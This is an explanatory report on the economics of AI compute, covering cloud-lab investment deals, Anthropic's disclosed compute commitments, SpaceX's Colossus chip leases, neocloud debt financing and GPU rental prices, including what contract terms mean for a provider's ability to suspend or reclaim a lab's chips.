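People often call these deals circular because a cloud company invests in a lab, which then pays the money back as rent. That description fits the early deals quite well but the recent ones much less well, because the rent has grown far larger than the investment.

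| Arrangement | Supplier's investment | Lab's spending commitment | Investment as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI (October 2025) | about $13 billion since 2019 | $250 billion | 5% |
| Amazon and Anthropic (April 2026) | up to $25 billion | at least $110.0 billion | 23% |
| Microsoft and Anthropic (November 2025) | up to $5 billion | at least $44.9 billion | 11% |

The labs must get the rest from customers or other investors. The suppliers' shares give them little formal power over Anthropic, so any hold Amazon and Google have over it comes from the chips they supply. "Strategic business partners" are the main holders of Anthropic's Class N stock, which has no vote on ordinary matters, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A special share that the founders control carries 50.1% of the general voting power, and an independent trust generally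 elects most of the board.

### Anthropic's commitments and its stated fears

A company that sells shares to the American public has to file a prospectus, called an S-1, that lists its obligations and risks. Anthropic filed one in October 2026 and amended it in November. Before that, outsiders could see very little. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* pointed out that Anthropic's two largest deals, with Google and Amazon, appeared in the suppliers' accounts only as part of bigger totals.

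Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, set out the terms from the amended version.

| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 – July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 – April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Pays the difference; can cancel only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
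| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 – June 2033 | $6.7 billion | Can cancel after a breach by Microsoft, or cancel any block of capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |

These minimums come to $276.2 billion, about 31% of the $895.4 billion of compute and infrastructure that Anthropic had signed for. The rest includes a series of leases from SpaceX. Other totals differ because they count different things. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted $475 billion or more for cloud purchases and up to $750 billion with leased chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion.

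Minimum payments protect the landlord's investment. Hart and Moore's tenant fears investing in a building someone else owns, but Amazon faced a similar risk as an owner when it filled a campus in Indiana with Trainium chips mainly for one customer, Anthropic. If Anthropic had been free to leave, it could have demanded a lower price once the campus was built. A ten-year commitment to minimum payments removes most of that threat, which gives Amazon less reason to limit what it builds.

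The same terms make it expensive for a lab to slow down. Anthropic owed $69.8 billion under all its commitments in the twelve months after September 2026, or about $190 million a day. If it halted a training run for three months because of something worrying in the model, it might save some electricity but would still have to pay for the chips. It could use them for other work, such as answering customers' requests, but a general pause in using compute would leave them idle. A lab that owned its chips would also lose money by leaving them idle, but the contracts add a fixed bill owed to another company.

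Anthropic can afford the bill for now. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. But roughly 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from business customers who pay by usage, Kahn reported, and many of them can cut back or leave with little notice. Anthropic told investors that it has to grow quickly to meet its commitments, which gives it a strong financial reason not to wait while other labs go ahead.

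The prospectus describes Anthropic's suppliers much as Grossman and Hart's theory would. Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, invest in it and buy its models, and Anthropic warned that they might "prioritize their own compute needs". It also warned that they may learn enough about its business and its need for chips to help their own strategies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning is weak evidence that a supplier has done any of this. Still, Pichai said publicly in the same month that he was putting DeepMind ahead of Cloud's near-term sales.

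Anthropic has two defences. The first is software, built over years, that sends each job to whichever chips suit it, across TPUs, Trainium and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, which makes it easier to move work away from any one landlord. The second is a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which partners will find the sites and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the compute from them for $125.2 billion over five years. Forlini described this as Anthropic setting up its own data centres, but in the terms used here Anthropic would still be a tenant, though not of its competitors. Google and Amazon are also among the partners that may finance its infrastructure, with up to $20 billion and $15 billion respectively, so Anthropic would not be fully independent of them.

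### What a landlord can see and suspend

The inspection and suspension terms in the big labs' contracts are mostly private. The cloud companies' standard terms are public and give some idea of the starting point, though a customer that spends $10 billion a year can surely negotiate better ones.

Under its standard customer agreement, Amazon promises not to look at a customer's content except to provide the service or obey the law. For a lab, that content would include its training data and model weights. Like any operator, Amazon can still monitor power use and network traffic, and it knows how many chips the customer is using and for how long. From that it could probably tell that a large training run had started, but not what the model was learning.

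Some landlords see more because contracts about models give them separate rights. Microsoft has a licence to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and runs many of them on its own machines. A lab that lets Amazon or Google sell its model through their clouds similarly gives them a part in running it. Owning the building alone would not give a landlord these rights.

Amazon's standard agreement allows it to suspend a customer that breaks the agreement or fails to pay, or whose activity threatens security, could harm Amazon's systems or could expose Amazon to legal liability. Google's standard terms give a customer that breaches its usage policy 24 hours to correct the problem before suspension, but allow immediate suspension in an emergency. A suspicion that a model might become dangerous is not clearly grounds for suspension under either company's terms. Amazon might argue that such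 a model was a security risk, but the lab's lawyers would certainly dispute that. Cloud companies have suspended customers before, but suspending a frontier lab would be a much bigger step. Anthropic's minimum alone equals about 19% of the $578 billion of signed business that Amazon's cloud had in September 2026, by Sean's calculation, and suspending Anthropic would damage a company that Amazon partly owns.

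When Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, nobody needs contractual grounds to stop the run. Pichai could order it stopped, much as the company paused other projects in 2024. That makes stopping quicker, but only if Google's leaders want to stop, since there is no separate cloud provider that may be able to cut off the compute, as there is with a rented cluster. The provider matters less for a model already in use, because Anthropic spreads its work over several clouds and each provider could turn off only its own part.

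### What the competition authorities have done

In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They used the agency's power to demand documents for the study. The report found that the cloud companies had received equity or a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, consultation rights, some forms of control and exclusivity. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud.

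The staff flagged that the deals could make chips and engineers harder for other developers to get, make it costlier for the labs to switch cloud providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their rivals lack. Anthropic told its investors something similar to the last point 21 months later. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Microsoft replied that its partnership had helped to create one of the world's most successful AI start-ups and had set off a wave of investment. That is true, and OpenAI's later freedom to sign with Oracle, Google and Amazon supports it, but OpenAI got that freedom by bargaining from a strong position, which a smaller lab would not have.

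Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether the partnerships amounted to mergers. It closed its reviews of Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic in 2024 without a full investigation. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control, partly because the January 2025 changes had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for compute by giving it access to other companies' chips.

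A separate CMA inquiry into the whole cloud market concluded in July 2025 that competition was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each received 30–40% of British spending on rented computing infrastructure, and fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. The inquiry blamed technical obstacles, fees for moving data out, and Microsoft's practice of charging more for some of its software on rival clouds. It recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose specific rules on them. The CMA said it would consider this early in 2026. Microsoft responded that the cloud market had never been so dynamic and competitive. Amazon called action against it unwarranted.

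The European Commission took a similar step in November 2025, when it opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, even though they do not meet the law's usual size thresholds. It aimed to finish both within about twelve months. A third investigation is examining whether the act suits cloud services, with a report due about six months later. Amazon warned that the designation could stifle invention and raise costs for European companies. Microsoft called the European cloud sector innovative and highly competitive, and said it would co-operate.

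The remedies under discussion would help an ordinary business move its databases, but they would do less for an AI lab, whose usual problem is that no other cloud provider has half a million spare chips. The British recommendation and the European gatekeeper investigations also leave out Google, the largest owner of AI compute, because it has a smaller share of the general cloud market.

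## Colossus, a lab's data centre leased to its rivals

Anthropic also rents chips from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which owns a competing lab, xAI. Musk founded xAI in 2023 to develop the Grok language models, and SpaceX acquired it in February 2026. xAI had built a large cluster, Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, to train Grok, and was adding a second, Colossus 2, at sites in Memphis and nearby Southaven, Mississippi. From May 2026, SpaceX leased much of this capacity to Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI.

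### How xAI built so quickly

xAI had the first cluster of Colossus 1 running in 122 days and the first cluster of Colossus 2 in 91, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX compared these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data centre. The comparison flatters Colossus 1, because the benchmark assumes empty land and xAI moved into the shell of an existing factory. Both counts also stop when the first cluster came online, which is well before the whole site was finished. Even so, xAI was much faster than most builders, and SpaceX kept up the pace. Its capacity rose from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in the year to mid-2026, Fortune (2026) reported, and reached about 1.7 gigawatts by the end of September.

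Waiting for a grid connection is often the slowest part of building a data centre. xAI avoided much of the wait by bringing in gas turbines on trailers, along with large batteries from Tesla, another Musk company. It could also afford to lose a lot of money. The AI business spent $12.7 billion on capital investment in 2025, about four times its revenue, and another $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026.

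xAI ran gas turbines in Memphis from 2024 without air permits, arguing that temporary machines did not need them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted 35 on the site in spring 2025, and the county health department approved 15 that July. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and people in this part of the city already lived near a good deal of heavy industry. Environmental groups have since sued over the turbines in Southaven, and SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that the case puts permits there at risk, according to Moneywise. If SpaceX lost those permits, its tenants could lose power too.

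Ownership explains only part of xAI's speed. xAI did not have to agree its plans with a landlord or convince one that the site would be profitable. But a company building for a tenant could have bought the same factory and rented the same turbines, and it would have faced the same permit rules.

Construction seems to have been cheap as well. An early draft of SpaceX's prospectus put the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, in a passage SpaceX later deleted. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* inferred that SpaceX could recover its spending in under a month. That can only be true of spending on the buildings, because a 300-megawatt site would cost $810 million at that rate, while the hardware in Colossus 1 cost about $7 billion when it had 200,000 chips. With hardware included, a better estimate is six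 months or more at the rent Anthropic first agreed to pay.

### Why SpaceX had chips to spare

SpaceX had trouble using Colossus 1 for its own models. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that engineers ran into delays when they tried to link the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away. The network equipment was ageing, and the building held a mixture of chip generations. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* listed H100s, H200s and the newer GB200s.

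These problems matter a lot in training, where thousands of chips work in step, exchange their results and wait for the slowest. An H100 can therefore hold back a much faster GB200, and a slow link between buildings can hold back all the chips. Inference is less affected because each copy of a model runs on only a small group of chips. SpaceX moved its training to Colossus 2, which uses only Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and Anthropic planned to use its leased chips mainly for inference.

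Anthropic used the extra compute almost immediately to raise its customers' usage limits, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. The lease therefore probably sped up AI development overall, by moving chips from a lab that could not use them well to one that could. It fits less well with SpaceX's stated strategy. SpaceX argued in its prospectus that control of the physical infrastructure will decide the future of AI, and that owning its clusters lets it train models faster, but it rented Colossus 1 to a competitor that owned very little infrastructure.

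### The terms of the leases

Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would lease all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 chips. By June the deal also covered part of Colossus 2, bringing the total to about 325,000 chips. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX delivered the capacity.

The exit terms took some time to become clear. SpaceX's first public filing, quoted by Willison (2026), said that either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Musk then posted that the deal was a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day notice period, and that SpaceX had asked for the short term. On 1 June SpaceX amended its prospectus to add that neither side could give notice in the first three months. Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, which may be what Musk meant. Reuters took him to mean that the notice period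 came after the 180 days, making nine months in total, but the filing is a better guide than his posts.

The two companies have since expanded and extended the deal. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared both companies' filings and found that by October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion. Its spending would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December. The two agreements now have fixed periods that end in January and March 2027, after which the 90-day clause applies again.

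Google agreed in June to lease about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, from October 2026 through June 2029. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) put the total at about $30 billion. SpaceX had to deliver the chips by 30 September. If it still hadn't delivered them all a month later, Google could cancel, or keep the chips it had received and pay proportionally less, according to Stocktwits' *SpaceX Lands $30B Google AI Compute Deal Ahead Of Record IPO*. Google reportedly owns about 6% of SpaceX.

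Reflection AI, which develops open-source models, is a much smaller tenant. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company pays $150 million a month for GB300 chips at Colossus 2. Nvidia makes those chips and also invested about $800 million in Reflection.

| Tenant | Monthly fee | Planned end | First date for notice | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (June terms) | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
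| Anthropic (October terms) | about $3.1 billion | 2029 | January and March 2027 | April and May 2027 |
| Google | $920 million | June 2029 | January 2027 | April 2027 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | December 2029 | October 2026 | about the end of 2026 |

The headline totals would be paid in full only if nobody leaves early. If Google gave notice on the first possible day, it would pay for about six months at the full rate, or $5.5 billion of the $30 billion. By contrast, Anthropic's contract with Amazon commits Anthropic to minimum payments for ten years.

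In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply compute to Cursor, which makes a tool for writing software with AI, and took an option to buy the company for $60 billion. The two have since signed a merger agreement, so SpaceX used compute to help win an acquisition as well as to earn rent.

### What the rent did to the owner

Leasing quickly improved the finances of SpaceX's AI business. New cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion of the business's $2.56 billion revenue in the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and its operating loss fell from $2.47 billion in the first quarter to $1.26 billion in the second. By the third quarter, a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's total revenue.

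*SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts rentals at more than half of SpaceX's income. That looks too high for the third quarter but could be true by early 2027. At full rates, the three leases bring in about $4.2 billion a month, or $12.5 billion a quarter, while the rest of the company earned roughly $9 billion in the third quarter.

SpaceX's own researchers now have to compete for chips with the labs that rent them. Udinmwen reported that Musk had sidelined the image and video generator Grok Imagine and had told engineers they could be fired for wasting chips. He also warned that renting out compute might prove more profitable than developing new AI. An estimate by robonomics, in *SpaceX*, implies that Anthropic and Google together had leased about 425,000 of the 770,000 chips (55%) at the two Colossus clusters by June. These were about 205,000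 of the 550,000 chips at Colossus 2 and all 220,000 at Colossus 1.

### The price per chip

An average month has 730 hours, so Google's fee works out as

*$920 million ÷ (110,000 chips × 730 hours) = $11.46 per chip-hour*

or about $11.50. This is not the price of a bare chip. The fee also covers ordinary processors, memory and what SpaceX calls "other related components", and because SpaceX runs the data centre it presumably includes electricity, cooling and maintenance. Google also pays for every hour, whether or not it uses the chips. If it kept them busy 80% of the time, each useful hour would cost $14.30.

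The same calculation for Anthropic's June terms gives $5.27 per chip-hour, including storage and networking. Most of the gap probably comes from the hardware, since Anthropic's 325,000 chips included many older H100s and H200s. Outsiders can't do the calculation for the October terms, because neither company has published how many chips the $3.1 billion a month will buy.

### Returned chips and lower rents

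In late November 2026, news outlets reported that SpaceX was cutting its chip rents and that Anthropic was giving some chips back. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (钛媒体, a Chinese technology site, 2026) and *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (自由時報, a Taiwanese newspaper, 2026) both base the story on a note that SemiAnalysis sent to its institutional clients, so they count as one piece of evidence.

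According to the note, SpaceX had cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from about $15–15.50 per chip-hour to $10–12. Small customers now pay roughly the same as large ones such as Google and Anthropic, which is consistent with the $11.50 above. Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering that cluster to new tenants from early 2027 at around $5 per chip-hour, about 23% below the market price that week.

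Demand for SpaceX's chips hasn't collapsed. The returned H200s are an older model, and Anthropic's total payments were still due to rise in December. Musk also said that Google wanted more compute (Kowalski, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, 2026), though he has an obvious interest in saying so. When reports suggested that Anthropic might stop renting altogether after mid-2027, he replied that SpaceX would happily take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite (凤凰网, *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力*, 2026).

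The price cuts weaken an argument SpaceX made in June to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. The SEC's staff had asked whether SpaceX should publish its contracts with Anthropic. SpaceX answered that it did not depend on them, partly because the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". It can probably still find those customers, but it may have to charge them less.

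### Could SpaceX take the chips back?

In May, Musk wrote of the leased capacity, "If compute gets super tight I said we might need it back", and promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". The reason he gave in that post was a shortage of chips, not Anthropic's behaviour. SpaceX likewise told investors that the agreements let it move the capacity to its own projects if needed.

The two companies' public summaries of the contracts do not mention a right to reclaim chips because of a tenant's conduct. The full contracts are private and may well have rules on acceptable use, as the big clouds' standard terms do. But SpaceX would hardly need a clause about conduct. According to the summaries, either side can leave on 90 days' notice once the fixed period is over, with no stated limit on the reason. An owner could use that right to cut off a tenant whose model it thought was dangerous, or only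 to weaken a competitor.

SpaceX could take back a large part of Anthropic's compute this way. The customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic paid SpaceX about $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in total on compute and infrastructure. SpaceX probably provided less than half of Anthropic's chips, because Anthropic pays more for short-term capacity. Under the October terms, SpaceX could recover the first part of its capacity by early April 2027 and the rest by the end of May.

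Anthropic would struggle to replace the chips that quickly. Cape Fear Advisors (*Anthropic, Amended*, 2026) pointed out that the SpaceX leases can end before the capacity meant to replace them arrives. Anthropic has another $213.8 billion of arrangements, but most of them still depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals, or include a party's right to terminate. It expected to spend only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027.

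Ending the leases would cost SpaceX about $37 billion a year in rent unless it found new tenants. Anthropic can also use the exit clause, and could leave SpaceX with hundreds of thousands of idle chips at three months' notice. Anthropic may have accepted such a short notice period, despite the risk of hold-up, because its software can move between clouds.

Musk would need little agreement from others to go ahead. He is SpaceX's chief executive and chairman, and his shares, which carry ten votes each, let him elect a majority of the board. But the notice period makes this a poor way to stop a dangerous model. Before losing the chips, a lab could finish a three-month training run and copy the model to another cloud.

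## Specialised GPU clouds and the price of renting

SpaceX began renting out chips because it had some to spare, whereas a neocloud buys chips to rent them out. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had more than 1.7 gigawatts of power running at the end of September 2026, about as much as SpaceX, and had contracted for over 4.6 gigawatts (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). It has no frontier lab that might need the chips back, but it also has no search engine or rocket business to pay for them, so it relies on loans and on customers who pay in advance. Its lenders therefore have considerable influence over which customers it takes.

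### Four ways to rent a chip

The main kinds of rental contract differ in who bears the risk of idle chips and who can end the contract.

| Contract | What the tenant promises | What the provider promises | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand | To pay for the hours it uses | The chip until the tenant stops, but no chip next time | Tests and small experiments |
| Interruptible | To pay for the hours it uses | Very little, since it can take the chip back at short notice | Jobs that can save their progress and restart |
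| Reserved | To pay for a set number of chips for weeks or months | Those chips for that period | A planned training run |
| Multi-year take-or-pay | To pay for years, whether or not it uses the chips | A large cluster, which it may build for that tenant | Frontier labs and large companies |

Interruptible chips are usually the cheapest by the hour, but they are a poor choice for a large training run because losing a few can stop the rest.

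Vast.ai is an online marketplace that relies heavily on the first two kinds of contract. Owners, who range from hobbyists to data-centre companies, list their machines at prices they choose. A tenant who wants an interruptible machine bids for it, and a higher bid from someone else pauses the first tenant's work. The marketplace spreads ownership more widely than any other arrangement described here. But the machines are scattered and linked only by ordinary internet connections, so a tenant can't easily combine them into one big cluster.

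CoreWeave mostly sells the fourth kind. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told investors on the *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that its typical contract lasts five years. By the end of September it had signed contracts for $132.5 billion of future revenue, about ten times what it expected to earn in 2026. CoreWeave (2026) warns that this revenue depends on delivering the service. Nearly two-thirds of its contracted power was not yet running.

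A few very large customers dominated the business at first. Microsoft alone provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to the prospectus CoreWeave filed before going public. By spring 2026, ten customers had each committed to spend at least $1 billion, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Financial trading firms had committed nearly $10 billion in total, including $6 billion that Jane Street added in a single quarter. CoreWeave's customers are therefore more varied than they were, but those committing $1 billion or more are still large companies.

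Nebius, an Amsterdam company that grew out of the Russian search firm Yandex, rents chips by the hour to start-ups and researchers. It too relies on large technology companies for much of its growth, and signed a $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft in September 2025.

### Borrowing against a customer's signature

A neocloud has to pay for its chips before it can collect any rent. CoreWeave usually signs a customer first, then sets up a subsidiary to hold the chips and the contract. Lenders advance most of the cost, the customer's payments go towards repaying them, and CoreWeave keeps what is left. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can take the chips. Take-or-pay contracts make this borrowing much easier, because the customer owes the money even if it has no work for the chips. In a 2025 call transcribed by Futu, CoreWeave's executives credited such contracts with keeping the company's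 borrowing cheap.

Loan terms depend heavily on the customer. In March 2026 CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion against chips and contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). Credit-rating agencies rate Meta "investment grade", meaning they think it is unlikely to default. The main agencies have not given OpenAI or Anthropic that rating, and loans against their contracts cost CoreWeave more.

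| Loan | Amount | Main customers behind it | Interest above the benchmark rate | Share of the cost lent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | Meta | 2.25 points | 90% |
| May 2026 | $3.1 billion | OpenAI and another | 4.50 points | 71% |
| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | Anthropic and Jane Street | 5.50 points | 70% |

*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found the same distinction in the terms of bonds CoreWeave sold in June. CoreWeave's subsidiaries may borrow up to 90% of the value of their collateral if a material portion of their contracts is with investment-grade customers, and up to 75% otherwise. A separate clause for OpenAI sets the limit at 75% unless OpenAI gets an investment-grade rating.

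These percentages make a large difference to how much a neocloud can build. If it has *E* dollars of its own and lenders advance a share *a* of the cost, it can buy chips worth

*E ÷ (1 − a)*

A neocloud with $1 billion of its own money could buy $10 billion of chips to serve Meta, but only $4 billion to serve a customer subject to the 75% borrowing limit. At the 70% CoreWeave got in August, the figure falls to $3.3 billion. A neocloud that wants to grow quickly therefore has good reason to serve Meta or Microsoft before a start-up, even if the start-up offers somewhat higher rent.

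The higher interest rate matters less. The hardware in xAI's Colossus 1 cost about $35,000 per chip. On a loan covering 70% of that, an extra 3.25 percentage points of interest adds roughly $800 per chip in the first year, or nine cents an hour.

Nvidia, CoreWeave's main supplier, also takes on some of the risk. It owns shares in CoreWeave and has agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of capacity that CoreWeave can't sell before April 2032 (vesperosint, *CoreWeave announced $28 billion in deal in 6 days*).

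### How lenders' terms changed in the autumn

CoreWeave also sells unsecured bonds, which give investors a claim on the company but not on any particular chips. Investors turned sharply against these bonds in October. Those issued in June at a yield of 9.675% were yielding about 15% by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Insurance against a CoreWeave default cost about 12% of the insured debt a year, according to a Reuters article quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). Wheatley's *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (2026) noted that some of the bonds yielded more than 16% by November.

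It isn't clear what set off the selling. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, suggested that rising interest rates on government debt contributed. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand a new kind of technology company. But investors had reason to worry. CoreWeave owed $46.9 billion at the end of September and paid $846 million in interest over the quarter, about four times its operating income of $207 million.

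Agrawal responded in November that the parent company did not intend to sell more unsecured debt at those yields through 2027. CoreWeave planned instead to borrow against another set of customer contracts. It expected an investment-grade rating for that loan, and early talks pointed to a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half what its unsecured bonds paid (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Lenders were still willing to finance AI chips, but they wanted a contract with a reliable customer before offering a reasonable rate.

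Nvidia's chief executive said in October that CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling. Cape Fear Advisors agreed that the average rate on CoreWeave's debt had fallen, from 9.49% to 8.41% in the first half of the year, but attributed this to the company repaying some very expensive old loans and adding cheap ones backed by stronger customers. When CoreWeave borrowed twice in the same way, the cost rose from 4.50 points in May to 5.50 in August. That rise came before the October sell-off, so lenders had started to worry by the summer.

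Customers have begun to provide some of the financing themselves by paying in advance. In the third quarter, CoreWeave received $2.1 billion more in prepayments than it earned by delivering prepaid services. That was more than its entire operating cash flow of just under $2 billion. It expected another $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. Global Data Center Hub called this probably the cheapest capital CoreWeave can raise. But a customer needs plenty of cash to pay for chips months early, so this financing also favours large customers.

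Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) reports that the neocloud Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi in October. Nebius will have to replace the loan when it matures, possibly on worse terms.

CoreWeave's debt affects control as well as growth. The company can move the chips that secure its August loan to a different customer only under conditions in the loan documents, so its lenders now hold part of the owner's residual control. About $41.6 billion of its debt is "recourse" debt, so the lenders can pursue CoreWeave itself for repayment, not only the subsidiary that holds the chips. CoreWeave also owes more than $9 million a day in interest, so it can't easily afford to suspend a big customer, even if it objects to that customer's model.

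### Rents rose, even for old chips

Computer hardware normally gets cheaper to rent as it ages, but in 2026 the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose. Epoch AI estimated the increase at about 30% by May and thought the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. CoreWeave then raised its prices by about 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter. A product that got both increases would cost about 38% more.

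Rents for older chips rose too. CoreWeave's managers said in November that its Hopper chips (the family that includes the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022) and its even older Ampere chips were renting for 30–50% more than in the second quarter. This figure comes from an earnings call rather than a published index, but it weakens the common argument that neoclouds' chips will lose their value before the loans are repaid. It doesn't refute that argument, because a shortage was holding rents up and may end before the loans do. CoreWeave's August loan runs for about five years, while the contracts behind it average three (The Energy Mag, *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread*, 2026), so the lenders are betting on what old chips will earn from 2029.

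The rental price of an H100 differs between completed rentals and advertised offers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared mid-October figures for both. An index of completed rentals from neoclouds stood at $2.74 per chip-hour, up 4.6% in 30 days. The median advertised price was 29% higher, at $3.53.

The first figure reflects what tenants paid, weighted by rental volume. The second comes from 36 on-demand listings by 34 providers, and may include offers that nobody accepted. Big tenants usually negotiate discounts, which pull down the first figure but don't appear in the second. The two measures also covered slightly different periods. The lower price is probably a better guide for a company that rents a lot of chips, and the higher one for somebody who wants a few chips today.

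Neither is easy to reconcile with the late-November price for H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s but more memory. SpaceX's discounted offer of about $5 for its returned H200s implies a market price near $6.50. The extra memory may explain some of the gap, and price rises since October may explain some more. The rest may be a premium for having tens of thousands of chips in one place, which an index of ordinary rentals would largely exclude.

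### What one large training run costs

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the amount above which California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, using the 16-bit arithmetic that is common in training. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so 40% of the peak is a reasonable assumption. The run then needs

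*10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds*

or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2.74 an hour this costs about $190 million. On 30,000 chips it would take about 96 days.

At the advertised price of $3.53, the bill rises to $245 million. At the $5 that SpaceX wanted for its H200s, it would be about $347 million. This may be the most realistic figure, because that offer was for a cluster of about 50,000 chips. None of these totals includes failed runs, earlier experiments, data or staff.

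Renting still looks cheap next to buying. At $35,000 per chip, 30,000 chips would cost over $1 billion, before electricity. A start-up with $200–350 million could therefore rent chips for a training run that it could not afford if it had to buy them.

That assumes a provider will rent out 30,000 chips for only 96 days. If the provider required a full year, the bill would be $720 million at $2.74 per chip-hour, and on a typical five-year CoreWeave contract it would be $3.6 billion. A company that expects many users might want the chips for that long anyway, since it can use them for inference after training. But a company that could easily afford 96 days at the hourly price might not be able to afford the longer contract.

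There are also few places to rent so many chips together. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists a CoreWeave cluster of 42,000 H200s and a cluster of 24,000 chips at Voltage Park, another neocloud. The run would take about 121 days on the Voltage Park cluster, and both clusters may already be rented out.

Smaller budgets can still pay for useful work. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, $100,000 rents 64 H100s for nearly 24 days. This is enough for about 5 × 10²² operations, which a university group could use to train a language model of a few billion parameters or adapt a much larger open one. The big run, at 10²⁶ operations, needs about 1,900 times as many. OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could have done that run in about 40 hours if the company had been able to use every chip at once.

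### Who gets the chips

Rental has let some new groups in. Most of CoreWeave's newer customers are not AI labs. They include the machinery maker Caterpillar, the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs and the writing-software company Grammarly. Rental also serves customers who could not buy the chips at any price, such as Chinese firms that use American chips abroad. Customers don't always have to rent whole chips, because CoreWeave also runs models for them and charges for the output. Yearly bookings for this service grew from $1 million to more than $100 million within months of its launch, but that is still less than 1% of the revenue CoreWeave expected for 2026.

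CoreWeave's August loan might help smaller customers more because it accepts shorter customer contracts, which the company said corporate customers prefer. Earlier loans generally required contracts as long as the debt. Even so, the two largest contracts behind the August loan reportedly belong to Anthropic and Jane Street.

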